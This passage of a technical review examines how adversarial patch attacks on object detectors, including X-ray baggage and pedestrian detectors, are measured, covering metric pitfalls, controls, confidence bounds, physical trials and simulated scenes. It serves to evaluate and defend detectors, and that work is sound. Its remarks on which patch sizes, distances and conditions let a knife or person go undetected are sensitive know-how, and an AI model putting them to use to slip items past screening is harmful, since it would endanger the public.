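Suppose a test set contains ten knives and the detector finds all of them with no false boxes, so its AP is 100%. A patch then causes ten false boxes, all with higher scores than the real detections. Precision at the k-th knife in the ranked list is now k / (10 + k), which rises from 1/11 for the first knife to 1/2 for the last. The average of the ten values is 33%, so AP has fallen by two thirds although the detector still finds every knife. (Many evaluations replace each precision value with the best one at any higher recall, a convention that *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) describes. With that convention, the AP here is 50%.) At a checkpoint, the false boxes would waste the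 staff's time but wouldn't let any knife through.

AP can also stay high when a patch succeeds, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose the ten knives all score 0.7 and a patch halves every score to 0.35, with no false boxes. The order of the detections has not changed, so AP is still 100%, but at an alarm threshold of 0.4 the detector now misses all ten knives. *Localization Recall Precision* points out that AP is insensitive to the scores and does not indicate which threshold to use. Lee and Kolter partly avoided this problem by discarding detections below a stated threshold before computing mAP. Misses at that threshold then lower mAP, but so do false boxes, and a reader cannot tell how much of the drop comes from each.

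*Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) raises a related difficulty with mAP, which treats each class separately and so best describes a system that can use a different threshold for each class. A detector with one threshold for all classes may do well on scissors and badly on folding knives, and mAP would not show it.

### Boxes that shrink or break up

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give examples of published attacks on pedestrian detectors in which a patch reduced mAP to nearly zero without making any person wholly undetected. In some images, the original box had broken into several smaller ones, while in others a single box covered only part of the person, such as the upper body. If a box's IoU with the true box is below 0.5, the software counts both a false positive and a miss. Cao and colleagues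 argue that a car would still brake for the upper half of a pedestrian, so the patch has not caused the dangerous failure.

The same argument applies to baggage. If the detector draws a box around half of a knife, a person will still examine the bag.

Of the nine earlier attacks that Cao and colleagues list, eight report mAP. (One of the eight is the patch of Thys and colleagues, who also gave recall at a fixed threshold.) A few of the papers add an attack success rate for physical tests:

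attack success rate = 1 − TP / (number of ground-truth objects)

This formula ignores false boxes, which removes one of the faults of mAP. But it needs an overlap rule to define a true positive, so a box around half a person still counts as a success for the attacker.

Cao and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which an attack succeeds on a person only if no predicted box touches that person's true box. But they then count success per image, which is easier to achieve because hiding any one person is enough. If a patch hides each person independently with a probability of 10%, it hides at least one person in 41% of images that contain five people (1 − 0.9⁵). Their own attack succeeded on at most 52% of images with detectors that were not used to compute it, so this figure can't be compared with a miss rate per person.

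In bag screening, a patch's success can be counted by item or by bag. If the detector misses a knife but raises a false alarm on a hairdryer in the same bag, the knife counts as a miss, but the bag counts as one that a human examined. A rule that accepts any overlap between the detector's box and the item can blur this distinction, because the hairdryer's box may touch the knife in a crowded bag. Reporting both counts avoids the problem.

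### Other things called success

Some papers measure the confidence score instead of counting detections. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports the average relative drop in score for its digital tests, where higher means a stronger attack. For its physical tests it reports the ratio of the score with the patch to the score without it, where lower means a stronger attack. It uses the ratio because aerial photography rarely produces two images that differ only in the patch. Neither figure gives a miss rate. At a detection threshold of 0.4, a 50% drop makes the detector miss an object that scored 0.6 (now 0.3) but not one that scored 0.9 (now 0.45).

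An average detection score hides how often the detector misses. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) averaged the highest detection score from each frame of their physical tests. A patch that holds the score at 0.45 in every frame has the same average as one that makes it alternate between 0.1 and 0.8. But at a threshold of 0.4, the detector never misses with the first patch and misses in half the frames with the second.

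The phrase "attack success rate" has several meanings besides the formula above and the score-drop rule of MohajerAnsari and colleagues. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a patch meant to work only when a trigger is present. It counts a success only if the patch works with the trigger and does nothing without it, so a patch that always hid an object would fail. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) found mAP and its recall counterpart too limited for measuring attacks, and added a "disappearance rate", in effect a miss rate, for hiding attacks. In X-ray work, *X-Adv* (2023) relies mainly on mAP and, for its targeted attacks, also counts missed items at a confidence of 0.8.

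In tests on the same set of pedestrian photographs, Yan and colleagues report that a patch made on YOLOv9 reduced mAP to 6.95%, and Thys and colleagues report a recall of 26.46%. The first patch may well be stronger, but these figures don't show that, because false boxes lower mAP but not recall, and the detectors also differ. Converting an mAP into a miss rate requires the underlying detections. A paper that published its detections, or the number of misses at several thresholds, would let readers compare the patches themselves.

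### A worked example with a control

Suppose a tester shows a detector 400 objects at a fixed alarm threshold. Its miss rate is 5% (20 objects) with no patch, 8% (32) with a control patch and 35% (140) with the adversarial patch. The control patch has the same size and position as the adversarial patch but no optimised pattern.

| Figure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
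| Raw miss rate | 140 / 400 | 35% | How often does an object with this patch get past the detector? |
| Gain over no patch | 35% − 5% | 30 points | How much does an attacker gain by adding the patch? |
| Gain over the control | 35% − 8% | 27 points | How much of the effect comes from the optimised pattern? |

The remaining 3 points of the gain come from covering part of the scene, which any sheet of that size would do.

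In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) define attack gain as the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it, within the same range of viewing conditions. They subtract the second rate because detectors also fail on difficult views without a patch. If a detector misses 60% of distant objects with a patch and 55% without one, the attack gain is 5 percentage points, so the patch has done little.

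Published results show how much a control can change a patch's apparent success. Bagley and colleagues digitally tested Thys and colleagues' patch on several detectors and compared it with a patch of random noise. Average precision without a patch was 100% by construction, as in the original study.

| Detector | AP with random noise | AP with the optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.23% | 24.97% |
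| DETR | 77.68% | 51.22% |
| YOLOv5x | 88.40% | 80.65% |

Noise accounts for about a tenth of the drop in average precision (AP) on YOLOv2, the detector used to compute the patch, but for more than half of the drop on YOLOv5x. On DETR, a transformer-based detector, AP fell by 49 points with the patch and by 22 points with noise alone. Without the noise control, a reader would greatly overestimate how well the patch's pattern transfers to other detectors.

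A report should include the raw miss rate as well as the gain over the control. If the control had also caused 140 misses, the gain would be zero, and reporting only that figure would make this detector look sound even though it missed 35% of the objects. An attacker would then need only something of the right size, with no optimisation. The test protocol should set which figure decides a pass.

The choice of denominator can also change the success rate. Thys and colleagues, like many others, used the detector's output on clean images as the ground truth, which excludes every object the detector missed in those images. In the example, 380 objects remain. If the detector still misses the original 20 with the patch, there are 120 new misses and the success rate is 120 / 380, or 31.6%.

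*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a method for certifying image classifiers under attack, uses another count. It divides by all the samples, but counts a failure only if the model was right before the attack and wrong after it. This count can differ from the attack gain, because a patch may accidentally help the detector find something. If the detector found 8 of the 20 objects it had missed without the patch, 128 of the 140 misses with the patch would be new. This count would then be 32%, while the attack gain would still be 30 points.

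### How sure a number of trials can make anyone

A second set of 400 objects would probably not give exactly 140 misses. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 30% to 40%. If the patch and control runs used different objects, the interval for the 27-point gain over the control is about 22 to 32 points. Using the same objects in both runs usually narrows that interval, because the differences between objects largely cancel out.

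A test that finds no misses needs a different calculation, since the usual formula would give an interval of zero width. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A test needs at least 299 trials, with no misses, to put the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate below 1%. If the true miss rate were 1% or more, a test of that size would have no misses at most 5% of the time. If there is one miss, the tester needs 473 trials to keep the bound below 1%.

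The trials have to be independent, and that is expensive. Packing a bag takes longer than scanning it, so a tester will want to scan each bag many times. Suppose that 300 clean scans come from 15 bags with 20 scans each. If the detector handles one scan of a bag well, it will probably handle the next one well too, so the twentieth scan adds less information than the first. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is:

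effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of scans per bag and ρ is the correlation between the results of two scans of the same bag. If we assume ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 300 scans are equivalent to about 62 independent trials. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 4.7%.

The 4.7% is a rule of thumb. The exact bound also depends on how the misses cluster, and one common model of clustering, the beta-binomial, gives about 2.6% for the same correlation. A test with no misses can't show whether misses cluster, so the tester has to assume a correlation or estimate it from other runs. If every scan of a bag gave the same result, the 300 scans would count as only 15 trials and the bound would be about 18%.

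Testing more bags lowers the bound more than scanning each bag more times. When ρ is 0.2, the approximation gives a bound of 1% for 72 bags scanned 20 times each (1,440 scans) or 108 bags scanned 5 times each (540 scans).

Video has the same problem because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Ten seconds of film can contain 300 frames, but a miss rate computed from them mostly reflects one person walking past one camera on one occasion. Bagley and colleagues object to success rates over video frames because pose, lighting and patch position differ between recordings, so the rates do not allow a fair comparison of patches.

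### What the bound leaves out

All these bounds apply only to the patches and conditions the tester sampled, in the proportions sampled. An attacker doesn't pick a patch or a position at random. Suppose an item gets past the detector in one arrangement out of every 200. The true miss rate over random arrangements is then 0.5%, and a test of 299 random arrangements has a 22% chance of finding no misses. The tester would then correctly report a miss rate below 1%, but an attacker who could find and reproduce the bad arrangement would get through every time.

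More trials of the same kind would tighten the bound but wouldn't fix this problem. The tester also has to search for failures by optimising patches against the detector, then measure the miss rate for the patches that work best.

For each setting of the attack, such as the number of optimisation steps, Feng and colleagues define the risk as the average rate at which the attack turns right answers into wrong ones. They take the maximum risk over all settings because the defender cannot control which one an attacker uses. The model passes only if the test rejects the hypothesis that at least one setting has a risk above the limit.

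Feng and colleagues compute a p-value for each setting and use the largest one, so the model has to pass under every setting. If a detector had no misses in 299 independent trials under each of ten settings, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the highest of the ten miss rates was below 1%. The guarantee covers only one type of attack, a fixed list of settings and a fixed attack budget (for their classifiers, the size of the change to the image), and it assumes independent samples. They note that nobody could control the risk if the attacker could choose any budget. For a patch, the nearest equivalent to the budget is its size, so a test result means little unless the tester reports the largest patch it covers.

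### The average and the worst case

Systems can rank differently by average and by worst case. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine defences against hiding patches on 11 detectors and gave both the mean and the minimum AP for finding people. PAD had a slightly higher mean than NAPGuard (76.12% against 75.94%) but a lower minimum (40.99% against 46.93%). Someone choosing by the mean would pick PAD, although an attacker able to choose the patch could reduce AP further against PAD than against NAPGuard, at least on the detector where PAD did worst.

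Success rates can vary even more with viewing conditions. Yuan and Zhang photographed printed patches on seven objects, such as a stop sign and a laptop, and recorded how often a classifier gave the label that the attacker wanted. The overall rate was 45.26%, but at angles of 45 degrees or more it was 0.19% from less than a metre away and 66.89% from one to three metres. The overall rate depends on how many photographs came from each position, so more close-ups from the side would have lowered it without any change to the patch. These are attack success rates, but a miss rate averaged over viewing conditions has the same weakness.

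The average can still be a useful estimate of how often the system will fail if the test conditions match those in use and the attacker has no control over them. The worst case is a better guide when the attacker can choose the conditions. An airport passenger controls only some of the conditions, since they pack the bag but do not operate the scanner. If a report gives both figures and the number of trials behind each, readers can decide which applies.

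The worst observed miss rate tends to overstate the true rate in that condition. Suppose the true miss rate is 10% in each of ten conditions and the tester runs 20 trials in each. There is a 76% chance that at least one condition will show a miss rate of 20% or more by luck. To find out whether a condition is really worse than the others, the tester has to run new trials in it and report their result separately from that of the original trials.

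## Measuring printed patches in the laboratory and outdoors

Most of the results so far come from patches that software pasted into photographs. When someone prints a patch and photographs it, the printer, the light, the viewing position, the camera's processing and the final resizing of the image all alter the optimised pattern before it reaches the detector.

### What happens between the file and the detector

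A patch's colours first change when it is printed, because a printer can produce only a limited range of colours, called its gamut. The non-printability score steers a patch towards that range but does not guarantee that the print will match the file. In a test described in *DOEPatch* (2023), researchers printed a patch of 300 by 300 pixels, 30 cm wide, on a white T-shirt and photographed it with a phone. Neighbouring pixels differed less in the photograph than in the file, which the paper attributes to colours that the printer could not reproduce. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) reports that colours printed on ordinary paper were less saturated, and that the result depended heavily on the camera and the surroundings.

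A limit on colours need not ruin a patch. The study *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) used a gamut measured from real inks, and found that these colours favoured the attack. It could not establish whether the attack lost strength in the physical world. The success rate in simulation was 0.121, and the physical trials, on a die-cast model vehicle indoors, showed only that the rate was probably no higher than 0.133. (For scale, 21 independent trials without a single success would give that bound.)

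Because paper reflects the light that falls on it, a printed patch darkens with the scene and takes on the tint of the lamps. On a glossy surface, a reflection can hide part of the pattern. Software can simulate some of these effects, but the simulation may be misleading. In the digital tests in *Breaking the Illusion*, a simple simulation of the printed patch worked about as well as the original file in the same position, but real prints performed differently.

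The patch covers fewer camera pixels as it gets farther from the camera. If the 300-pixel patch on the T-shirt covers 100 camera pixels from side to side, each camera pixel averages a 3 by 3 block of pattern pixels. At three times the distance, the patch covers about 33 camera pixels from side to side, and each one averages a 9 by 9 block. Detectors usually shrink the image before processing it. If the software halves the image's width, each remaining pixel averages a block of about 18 by 18. A fine black-and-white checkerboard turns plain grey well before that point.

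Bagley and colleagues tried to make patches survive this averaging by building them from regions of uniform colour. The attack was ineffective with fewer than about 1,000 regions, and using more than that did not improve it. An attacker can therefore give up a limited amount of fine detail without weakening the patch.

A flat patch looks narrower when viewed at an angle. It appears 71% as wide from 45 degrees to the side as it does face-on, and half as wide from 60 degrees. The effect is easy to measure at many angles on a computer. *AngleRoCL* (2025) reports success rates from −90 to 90 degrees in one-degree steps, for five detectors in six environments. A physical test of the same 181 angles would need a separate set-up for each one or a motorised turntable.

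Software inside the camera also removes noise and adjusts colour, and how it does this varies between camera models. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) reports that earlier physical attacks assumed the lens, sensor and processing would leave the pattern intact. It describes attacks on individual camera types that exploit the small differences between them. The same patch and detector can therefore give different results with two cameras, so a test with a phone may not predict the result with the installed camera.

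Finally, something such as a hand or a strap may cover part of the patch. In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary optimisation makes every part of a pattern depend on the rest, so a little damage can disable all of it. In their digital tests, which also varied angle and light, YOLO v2 had an average precision (AP) of 32.87% under the patch of Thys and colleagues. AP rose to 51.47% with 10% of the patch covered and to 74.72% with 30% covered. Cheng and colleagues then computed a patch while making random blocks of it transparent, so the remaining blocks had to work without them. Under this patch, AP was 20.06% with nothing covered, 22.35% with 10% covered and 45.90% with 30% covered. A patch that fails when partly covered may therefore fail because the attacker did not prepare it for covering.

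### Cardboard figures and a screen

Two printed patches are hard to compare fairly when so many things change at once. In November 2025, Bagley and colleagues proposed a protocol that holds nearly everything fixed except the pattern. A life-size cardboard figure of a celebrity stands in a laboratory with controlled lighting, and a flat screen on the figure displays the patch. The tester switches patches by changing the picture on the screen, so the patch's position, size and tilt stay exactly the same.

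The researchers used six figures at distances of 2 to 9 m and at angles of up to 45 degrees to each side and 20 degrees up and down. The controls were a blank black screen and a patch of random noise. For each patch, the researchers averaged the highest detection score from each recorded frame.

They also tested the patches digitally on YOLO v2, the detector under attack, and on other detectors. Clean photographs again have an AP of 100% by construction. In the table, "AdvPatch" is the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues, and the new patch is the one of two that did better against YOLO v2.

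| Detector | AP with random noise | AP with AdvPatch | AP with the new patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (used to compute the patches) | 92.23% | 24.97% | 16.28% |
| YOLOv5n (smallest YOLOv5) | 91.89% | 34.55% | 33.91% |
| YOLOv5s | 93.75% | 33.25% | 44.20% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.69% | 74.14% | 66.48% |
| YOLOv5l | 86.45% | 75.29% | 69.14% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54% | 72.55% | 71.11% |

Transfer gets much weaker as the detectors get larger. On YOLOv5x, the largest, AP with the new patch was 77.83%, only about 11 points below the noise control. Bagley and colleagues write that their patches outperform the older AdvPatch even where they transfer least well, but on YOLOv5s AdvPatch beat both new patches.

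Selection may also explain part of the lead on YOLO v2. Bagley and colleagues varied the number of regions, the weight on position and the smoothness term, which allows up to 216 combinations, and presented two of the resulting patches. If they picked those two for their scores, they compared the best of many new patches with a single old one.

In the physical tests, the new patches usually lowered the detection score more than AdvPatch did, but the curves were erratic. The score for the cardboard figures fell as the camera moved back, even with no patch or with random noise, so a tester has to subtract a control at each distance, as the attack gain does. The patches generally became less effective with distance too, but in several cases the score jumped sharply from one distance to the next. Bagley and colleagues suspect that losses in the imaging process and ambient light were responsible.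 The patches only roughly followed the pattern they expected, which was to work best face-on and weaken evenly towards each side, and some still worked at the most extreme angles.

Because of these jumps, a detector can pass at 4 m and 6 m but fail at 5 m. If the score changed smoothly, a tester could measure at three or four distances and estimate the rest, but with an erratic score this can miss failures.

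They also ran the transfer experiments physically, but the results "were not good enough to be reported". A table of the failed transfers would have been one of the more useful parts of the paper, because physical transfer figures are rare, unlike digital ones.

The screen makes the comparison repeatable but less realistic. It emits light, so the patch stays equally bright when the room gets darker, and a result under one set of lamps is weak evidence of how a paper patch would perform under another. The screen can also show colours that a printer can't, and it never creases. These differences probably help the attacker, although reflections on the glass could hinder the attack. The figures are also simplified, since they don't move and, unlike a person, become thinner when seen from the side. The blank-screen control deals with part of that problem, because the figure behind it is equally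 thin.

I think the protocol is the best of those described here for ranking two patterns against the same detector. It cannot estimate how often a printed patch would hide a real person, because the test uses no printed patches or real people.

### People, cars and weather

Bagley and colleagues also ran tests on people, comparing one of their new patches with AdvPatch as the wearer turned, moved sideways and stretched. Both patches had partial success but failed in most positions that involved turning or moving. They warn against comparing the scores frame by frame because nobody can repeat a pose exactly, a problem the cardboard was meant to solve.

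Cheng and colleagues measured attack success rates against YOLO v2 in physical trials. Three people of different ages and heights wore posters on their chests, and the researchers took 36 frames from each video, or 108 images per condition. They counted the attack as successful in a frame if the detector gave the person a confidence below 0.5 or a box with an IoU below 0.5.

| Poster | 1.5 m | 3 m | 4.5 m | One hand over the poster | Outdoors |
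|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 12.0% | 59.3% | 0% | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Hu and colleagues | 56.5% | 81.5% | 16.7% | 70.4% | 36.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 70.4% | 89.8% | 83.3% | 95.8% | 56.8% |

All three posters worked best at 3 m, so the effect does not simply fade with distance. The first poster succeeded in more than half the frames at 3 m, but it would have seemed weak to a tester who stood only at 1.5 m and harmless to one who stood only at 4.5 m.

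There are reasons to be cautious about the rates. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their patch sometimes makes the detector draw a person's box in the wrong place, and their rule counts this as a success even though the person is not hidden. Nobody wore a poster with an unoptimised pattern, so the table doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the pattern. The 108 images come from only three people, and frames from one video resemble each other. Some of the rates are impossible with 108 images (2.1%, or 2.08% before rounding, would be about 2.25 images), so the sample must have been different in some conditions.

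Clothes covered in a repeating version of the pattern did better than posters, which are easier to block with a hand. The clothes succeeded in every frame at 1.5 and 3 m, in 86.4% of frames at 4.5 m and in 68.5% outdoors.

Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 types of patch with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 m, at five light levels and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees. Here the patches' effect did decline with distance: AP rose from about 60% at 3 m to 85% at 9 m. The effect also declined in stronger light. Defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of face-on. The set has 540 frames, or 18 per patch, and the distances and light levels alone make 15 combinations. The trends across all the patches are informative, but 18 frames are too few to show where any one patch stops working.

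Outdoors, the tester can't control the light or, usually, the exact position. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* reports tests on cars filmed from about 40 m up and from a drone at about 60 m. The tests used the same YOLOv3 detector that the patches had been computed against. One kind of patch was a sheet of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 m on the car's roof, and the other was a set of strips on the ground around the car. In the digital tests, the strips reduced the detector's score by 85.51% and the roof patch by 72.59%. In the physical tests on the side street, the roof patch worked better. It lowered the score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value, while the strips lowered it only to 43% in one case and 75% in another.

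The paper treats this as a discrepancy between the digital and physical worlds. However, the roof patch was already slightly stronger in the digital tests when measured by mAP, which it lowered from 56.22% to 5.98%, compared with 7.46% for the other patch. At least part of the reversal therefore comes from the choice of measure.

In the digital controls, a random pattern on the roof reduced mAP from 56.22% to 20.01%, so covering the roof accounted for about 72% of the total drop. The physical score is based on comparing frames with and without the patch, so it doesn't separate the effect of covering the roof from the effect of the patch's pattern. Any large sheet on the roof might have hidden the cars quite well.

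Light had no consistent effect in these films. In the car park, one roof patch left 51% of the score in a recording made in sun and 21% in another made in shade, while on the side street sun and shade gave similar results. The whole set is only about five minutes of film of three cars (7,351 frames at 25 frames per second).

### Two older benchmarks

Trials like these are expensive, and other researchers can't repeat them exactly. Two earlier projects tried to solve this by publicly releasing images. Their measurements are now mainly of historical interest because the detectors tested date from 2022 or earlier, but the design of both projects is still instructive.

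Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) published *APRICOT*, a set of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. They computed a round and a square patch for each pairing of ten kinds of object with three detectors, and printed them 10 inches wide on matte card. Twenty volunteers then photographed the patches with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors, from distances and angles they chose. These are appearing attacks, meant to make the detector report an object that isn't there, so APRICOT gives no miss rate and doesn't directly measure whether a patch can hide a knife.

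Its comparison of digital and physical results is still worth studying. The rates below come from testing each patch on the detector used to compute it, at a confidence threshold of 0.3.

| Detector | Chosen object reported, digital | Chosen object reported, physical | Any object reported, digital | Any object reported, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
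| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The printed patches' lower success rates may partly reflect their size, since they generally filled about 2% of the image when photographed, while the digital patches filled 5% to 25%. Among patches that filled less than 10%, Faster R-CNN reported the chosen object for 7% of the digital patches and 15% of the printed ones, so the apparent loss from printing disappears for that detector and measure once size is roughly matched. Detections of any object were still less frequent for printed patches (41%) than for digital ones (80%), but even in this group the printed patches were probably smaller.

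The figures for "any object" include some mistakes that have little to do with the patches' optimised patterns. Square patches were often classified as kites and round ones as doughnuts. A brightly coloured card with no computed pattern might have had the same effect, but the volunteers had no such card to photograph.

The volunteers' photographs also cover the conditions unevenly. Only 1.5% of them, about 15 pictures, show a patch from more than 45 degrees, which is too few to draw conclusions about steep angles. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later improved the annotations by adding patch outlines and more accurate boxes, but it did not improve the sample.

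Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, used real photographs of 14,651 road signs, but the patches in them are not real. Software renders a patch onto each sign, matching its perspective and its light, so researchers can test any new patch on thousands of signs without printing it. The lighting step is a simple formula:

rendered patch = α · P + β

Here P is the original patch, and α and β adjust contrast and brightness to match the sign in the photograph. To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a printed patch. Matching the full perspective reduced the average error at the patch's corners by about a third compared with only moving and scaling the patch. This check covers the patch's position and colours, but not whether a detector would miss the same signs with a rendered patch as with a printed one.

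A 10-by-10-inch patch raised the miss rates of three undefended detectors by 11 to 18 percentage points, counting mislabeled signs as missed. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than earlier work had suggested. The threat depends on patch size, though. With two 10-by-20-inch patches, the miss rate of Faster R-CNN rose from 4.3% to 50.0%, and the other two detectors reached 62.8% and 72.8%. The attacker also had only five photographs of each kind of sign to compute a patch from, and Hingun and colleagues note that more photographs might help the attacker.

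On a version of the benchmark with 11 groups of signs, a small patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 39.2% of cases. On the older test, which pastes artificial signs onto street scenes, the rate was 73.1%. Each test used patches computed on its own images, so the difference does not come from the scoring alone. The signs that were easiest to attack in one test were not reliably the easiest in the other, so an evaluator can't correct the older test by subtracting a fixed amount. Lighting mattered more than perspective. When the software left out the lighting step, the patches looked too bright, and the attack success rate rose by 23 percentage points on one detector and 14 on another.

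The newer dataset of Zheng and colleagues is far larger, with 94 types of patch and 94,000 images, but software added those patches to the images. Their only photographs are the 540 frames already described, so the dataset does not replace APRICOT as a collection of printed patches in everyday places. Yuan and Zhang point out that APRICOT and REAP both consist of fixed images, so a tester cannot step back from a patch to see whether it still works. They instead reconstruct the scene on a computer.

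### Videos of successes

Many papers present their physical results as a video or a row of photographs in which the detector draws boxes around everyone except the person with the patch. These images show that the attack worked at least once, but not how often it works, and readers rarely learn how much footage the researchers shot to get them.

If a patch hides its wearer in one clip out of five, someone who films ten clips has an 89% chance of getting at least one success. A viewer who sees only that clip can't distinguish the patch from one that never fails. Researchers may show only that clip without intending to deceive anyone, because most people choose a clear example when they make a figure.

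A paper can claim more than its evidence supports. Yan and colleagues write that when volunteers wore their patch, the detector "completely fails" and the person becomes invisible. They call this result conclusive before presenting the trials that measure the effect of distance and angle.

Bagley and colleagues also complain about isolated successes, and Hingun and colleagues add that small physical tests differ in angle, light, distance and printer, so their results cannot be compared. A video would be much more informative if it came with the number of clips filmed, the rule for choosing the frames, and footage of the same person in the same place with a control patch.

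The small bottle test by MohajerAnsari and colleagues covered only distances up to 54 cm from the camera and tilts up to 10 degrees. Without the patch, the detector had recognised the bottles with a confidence above 0.90. The paper lists the outcome of every condition, so readers can apply their own definition of success.

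## Measuring patches in simulated and reconstructed scenes

A tester who photographs one printed patch at five distances, nine angles and four light levels needs 180 set-ups, and another 180 for the next patch. The tester still can't safely interpolate between these set-ups, because Bagley and colleagues found that a detector's score can jump between one distance and the next. Repeating the same drive past a patched sign on a public road would also be dangerous.

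Software can produce more views of a patch at lower cost in three ways. It can paste a transformed copy of the patch into photographs, place the patch in an artificial world such as a driving simulator, or rebuild a real place from photographs and attach the patch to an object there. All three methods produce thousands of images quickly, but the results are useful only if the patch affects the classifier in those images as a printed one would.

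### Pasting into photographs

Software that pastes a patch into an image treats the patch as a flat picture. It squeezes the picture to imitate a view from the side and lowers the pixel values to imitate a dim room, so the test omits any effect that these formulas don't include.

*Breaking the Illusion* compares a printed Lee and Kolter patch with a digitally pasted version in the same indoor scene, using YOLOv3 as the detector. Rotation affected the two versions similarly, although the pasted one was stronger. Both kept working when tilted up to about 40 degrees away from the camera but stopped working when turned more than about 20 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise.

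The printed patch and the digitally pasted patch responded differently to light. With the camera's exposure fixed, the printed patch lost its effect once the lamp was bright enough to overexpose the image, while the pasted patch worked equally well at every brightness. Under a coloured lamp, the printed patch failed over a wide range of hues that barely affected the pasted one. The researchers then trained a small network to find the digital colour adjustment that best imitated the lamp, but the detector's mAP was still 0.40 with the real lamp and 0.14 with the imitation, so the pasted patch looked far more damaging than the printed one. The exact size of that gap is unreliable because the network had only 28 images, with just one used for testing.

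*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) also reports that pasting overstated the patches' effect. Pasted patches lowered the average confidence of YOLOv3 from 0.96 to 0.55 and that of Faster R-CNN from 0.98 to 0.77. When the same patches were printed, the averages were 0.88 for YOLOv3 and 0.93 for Faster R-CNN, and the detectors still found all the objects.

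How much tests on artificial signs overstate a patch's success depends on the detector. In the road-sign tests by Hingun and colleagues, a small patch succeeded against an ordinary Faster R-CNN nearly twice as often on artificial signs as on photographed signs with realistic rendering. After adversarial training, in which the detector learns from patched images, the patch succeeded on 43.9% of the artificial signs and 5.1% of the photographed ones, a more than eightfold difference.

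### Driving simulators

In a driving simulator, the patch is an object in a 3D world. It narrows, shrinks and disappears behind other objects as the car moves, without anyone writing a separate formula for each effect. A tester can also repeat a drive, changing only the patch. Patch researchers often use CARLA, an open-source simulator with several built-in towns.

The patch that does the most damage when pasted into photographs may not be the strongest in the CARLA simulator. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues attacked networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. They made some patches with EOT, which averages over random changes of view, and others without it. The patches made without EOT did more damage when pasted into street photographs, but they had no adversarial effect in CARLA. The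 EOT patches still worked there, though not strongly.

Nesti and colleagues also printed a patch on a billboard and found such attacks "notably less effective in the real world". Their work shows that the CARLA simulator is a harder test than pasting, but it does not show that the simulator's success rates are accurate, because they did not study how well its results apply to real streets.

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes patches computed in one town in the CARLA simulator and tested over 400 frames in another. YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 performed worse on CARLA's images because these differ from real ones. A detector that already performs poorly on simulated images may be unusually easy to fool, which could raise the success rate measured in the simulator. Random patches also caused some errors, so simulated tests need a control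 patch, just as physical tests do.

Testers can only use objects and places that somebody has modelled. Zhu and colleagues put their patch on trucks because a flat, regular patch suits a flat surface. A tester interested in a particular junction or entrance hall would have to model it first.

### Rebuilding a real scene

AdvScene, which Yuan and Zhang published in May 2026, builds the 3D world from photographs of a real place. It works in four steps.

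1. Someone photographs the scene from many positions, with no patch in it, and the software builds a 3D model from the photographs.
2. The tester picks one view, called the anchor view, and computes a patch for it with an existing attack.
3. The software attaches the patch to the object's surface in the model.
4. It renders the model from thousands of camera positions and runs the classifier or detector on every image.

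3D Gaussian splatting builds the model in step 1 from many soft-edged blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. The software adjusts the blobs until views rendered from the model match the photographs, and it can then render views that nobody photographed.

Step 3 is the hard step because the patched image shows the scene from only one side. From a fixed camera position, a patch floating halfway between the camera and a stop sign can look exactly like one stuck to the sign. When the camera moves, the floating patch appears to slide off the sign, and any success or failure after that is not evidence of how a real sticker would perform.

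Yuan and Zhang deal with this in two ways. First, they recolour the blobs that already form the object's surface and add many small new ones to carry the fine detail. The new blobs start on a flat plane fitted to the visible front of the object, and the software keeps them close to it. Second, they use other views of the unpatched scene to check that nothing has changed outside the area where the patch should appear.

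Removing the rule that ties the new blobs to the surface made the patch match the anchor image slightly better (an error of 0.115 instead of 0.127), but increased the depth error in other views from 0.124 to 0.135. A close match in the anchor view therefore doesn't prove that the patch is in the right place.

The result of step 4 is a map of where the patch works, which Yuan and Zhang call its operational envelope:

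E = { θ in Θ : S(θ) = 1 }

Here θ is one viewing condition, Θ is the set of all conditions under study, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under θ and 0 if it fails. A condition has nine parts: three for the direction the camera points, three for its position relative to the object, and three for the lens and framing. A patch's envelope is the set of conditions under which it works, such as distances of 1 to 3 m and angles within 30 degrees of face-on. A single success rate is the share of tested conditions that fall inside the envelope.

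### Comparison with printed patches

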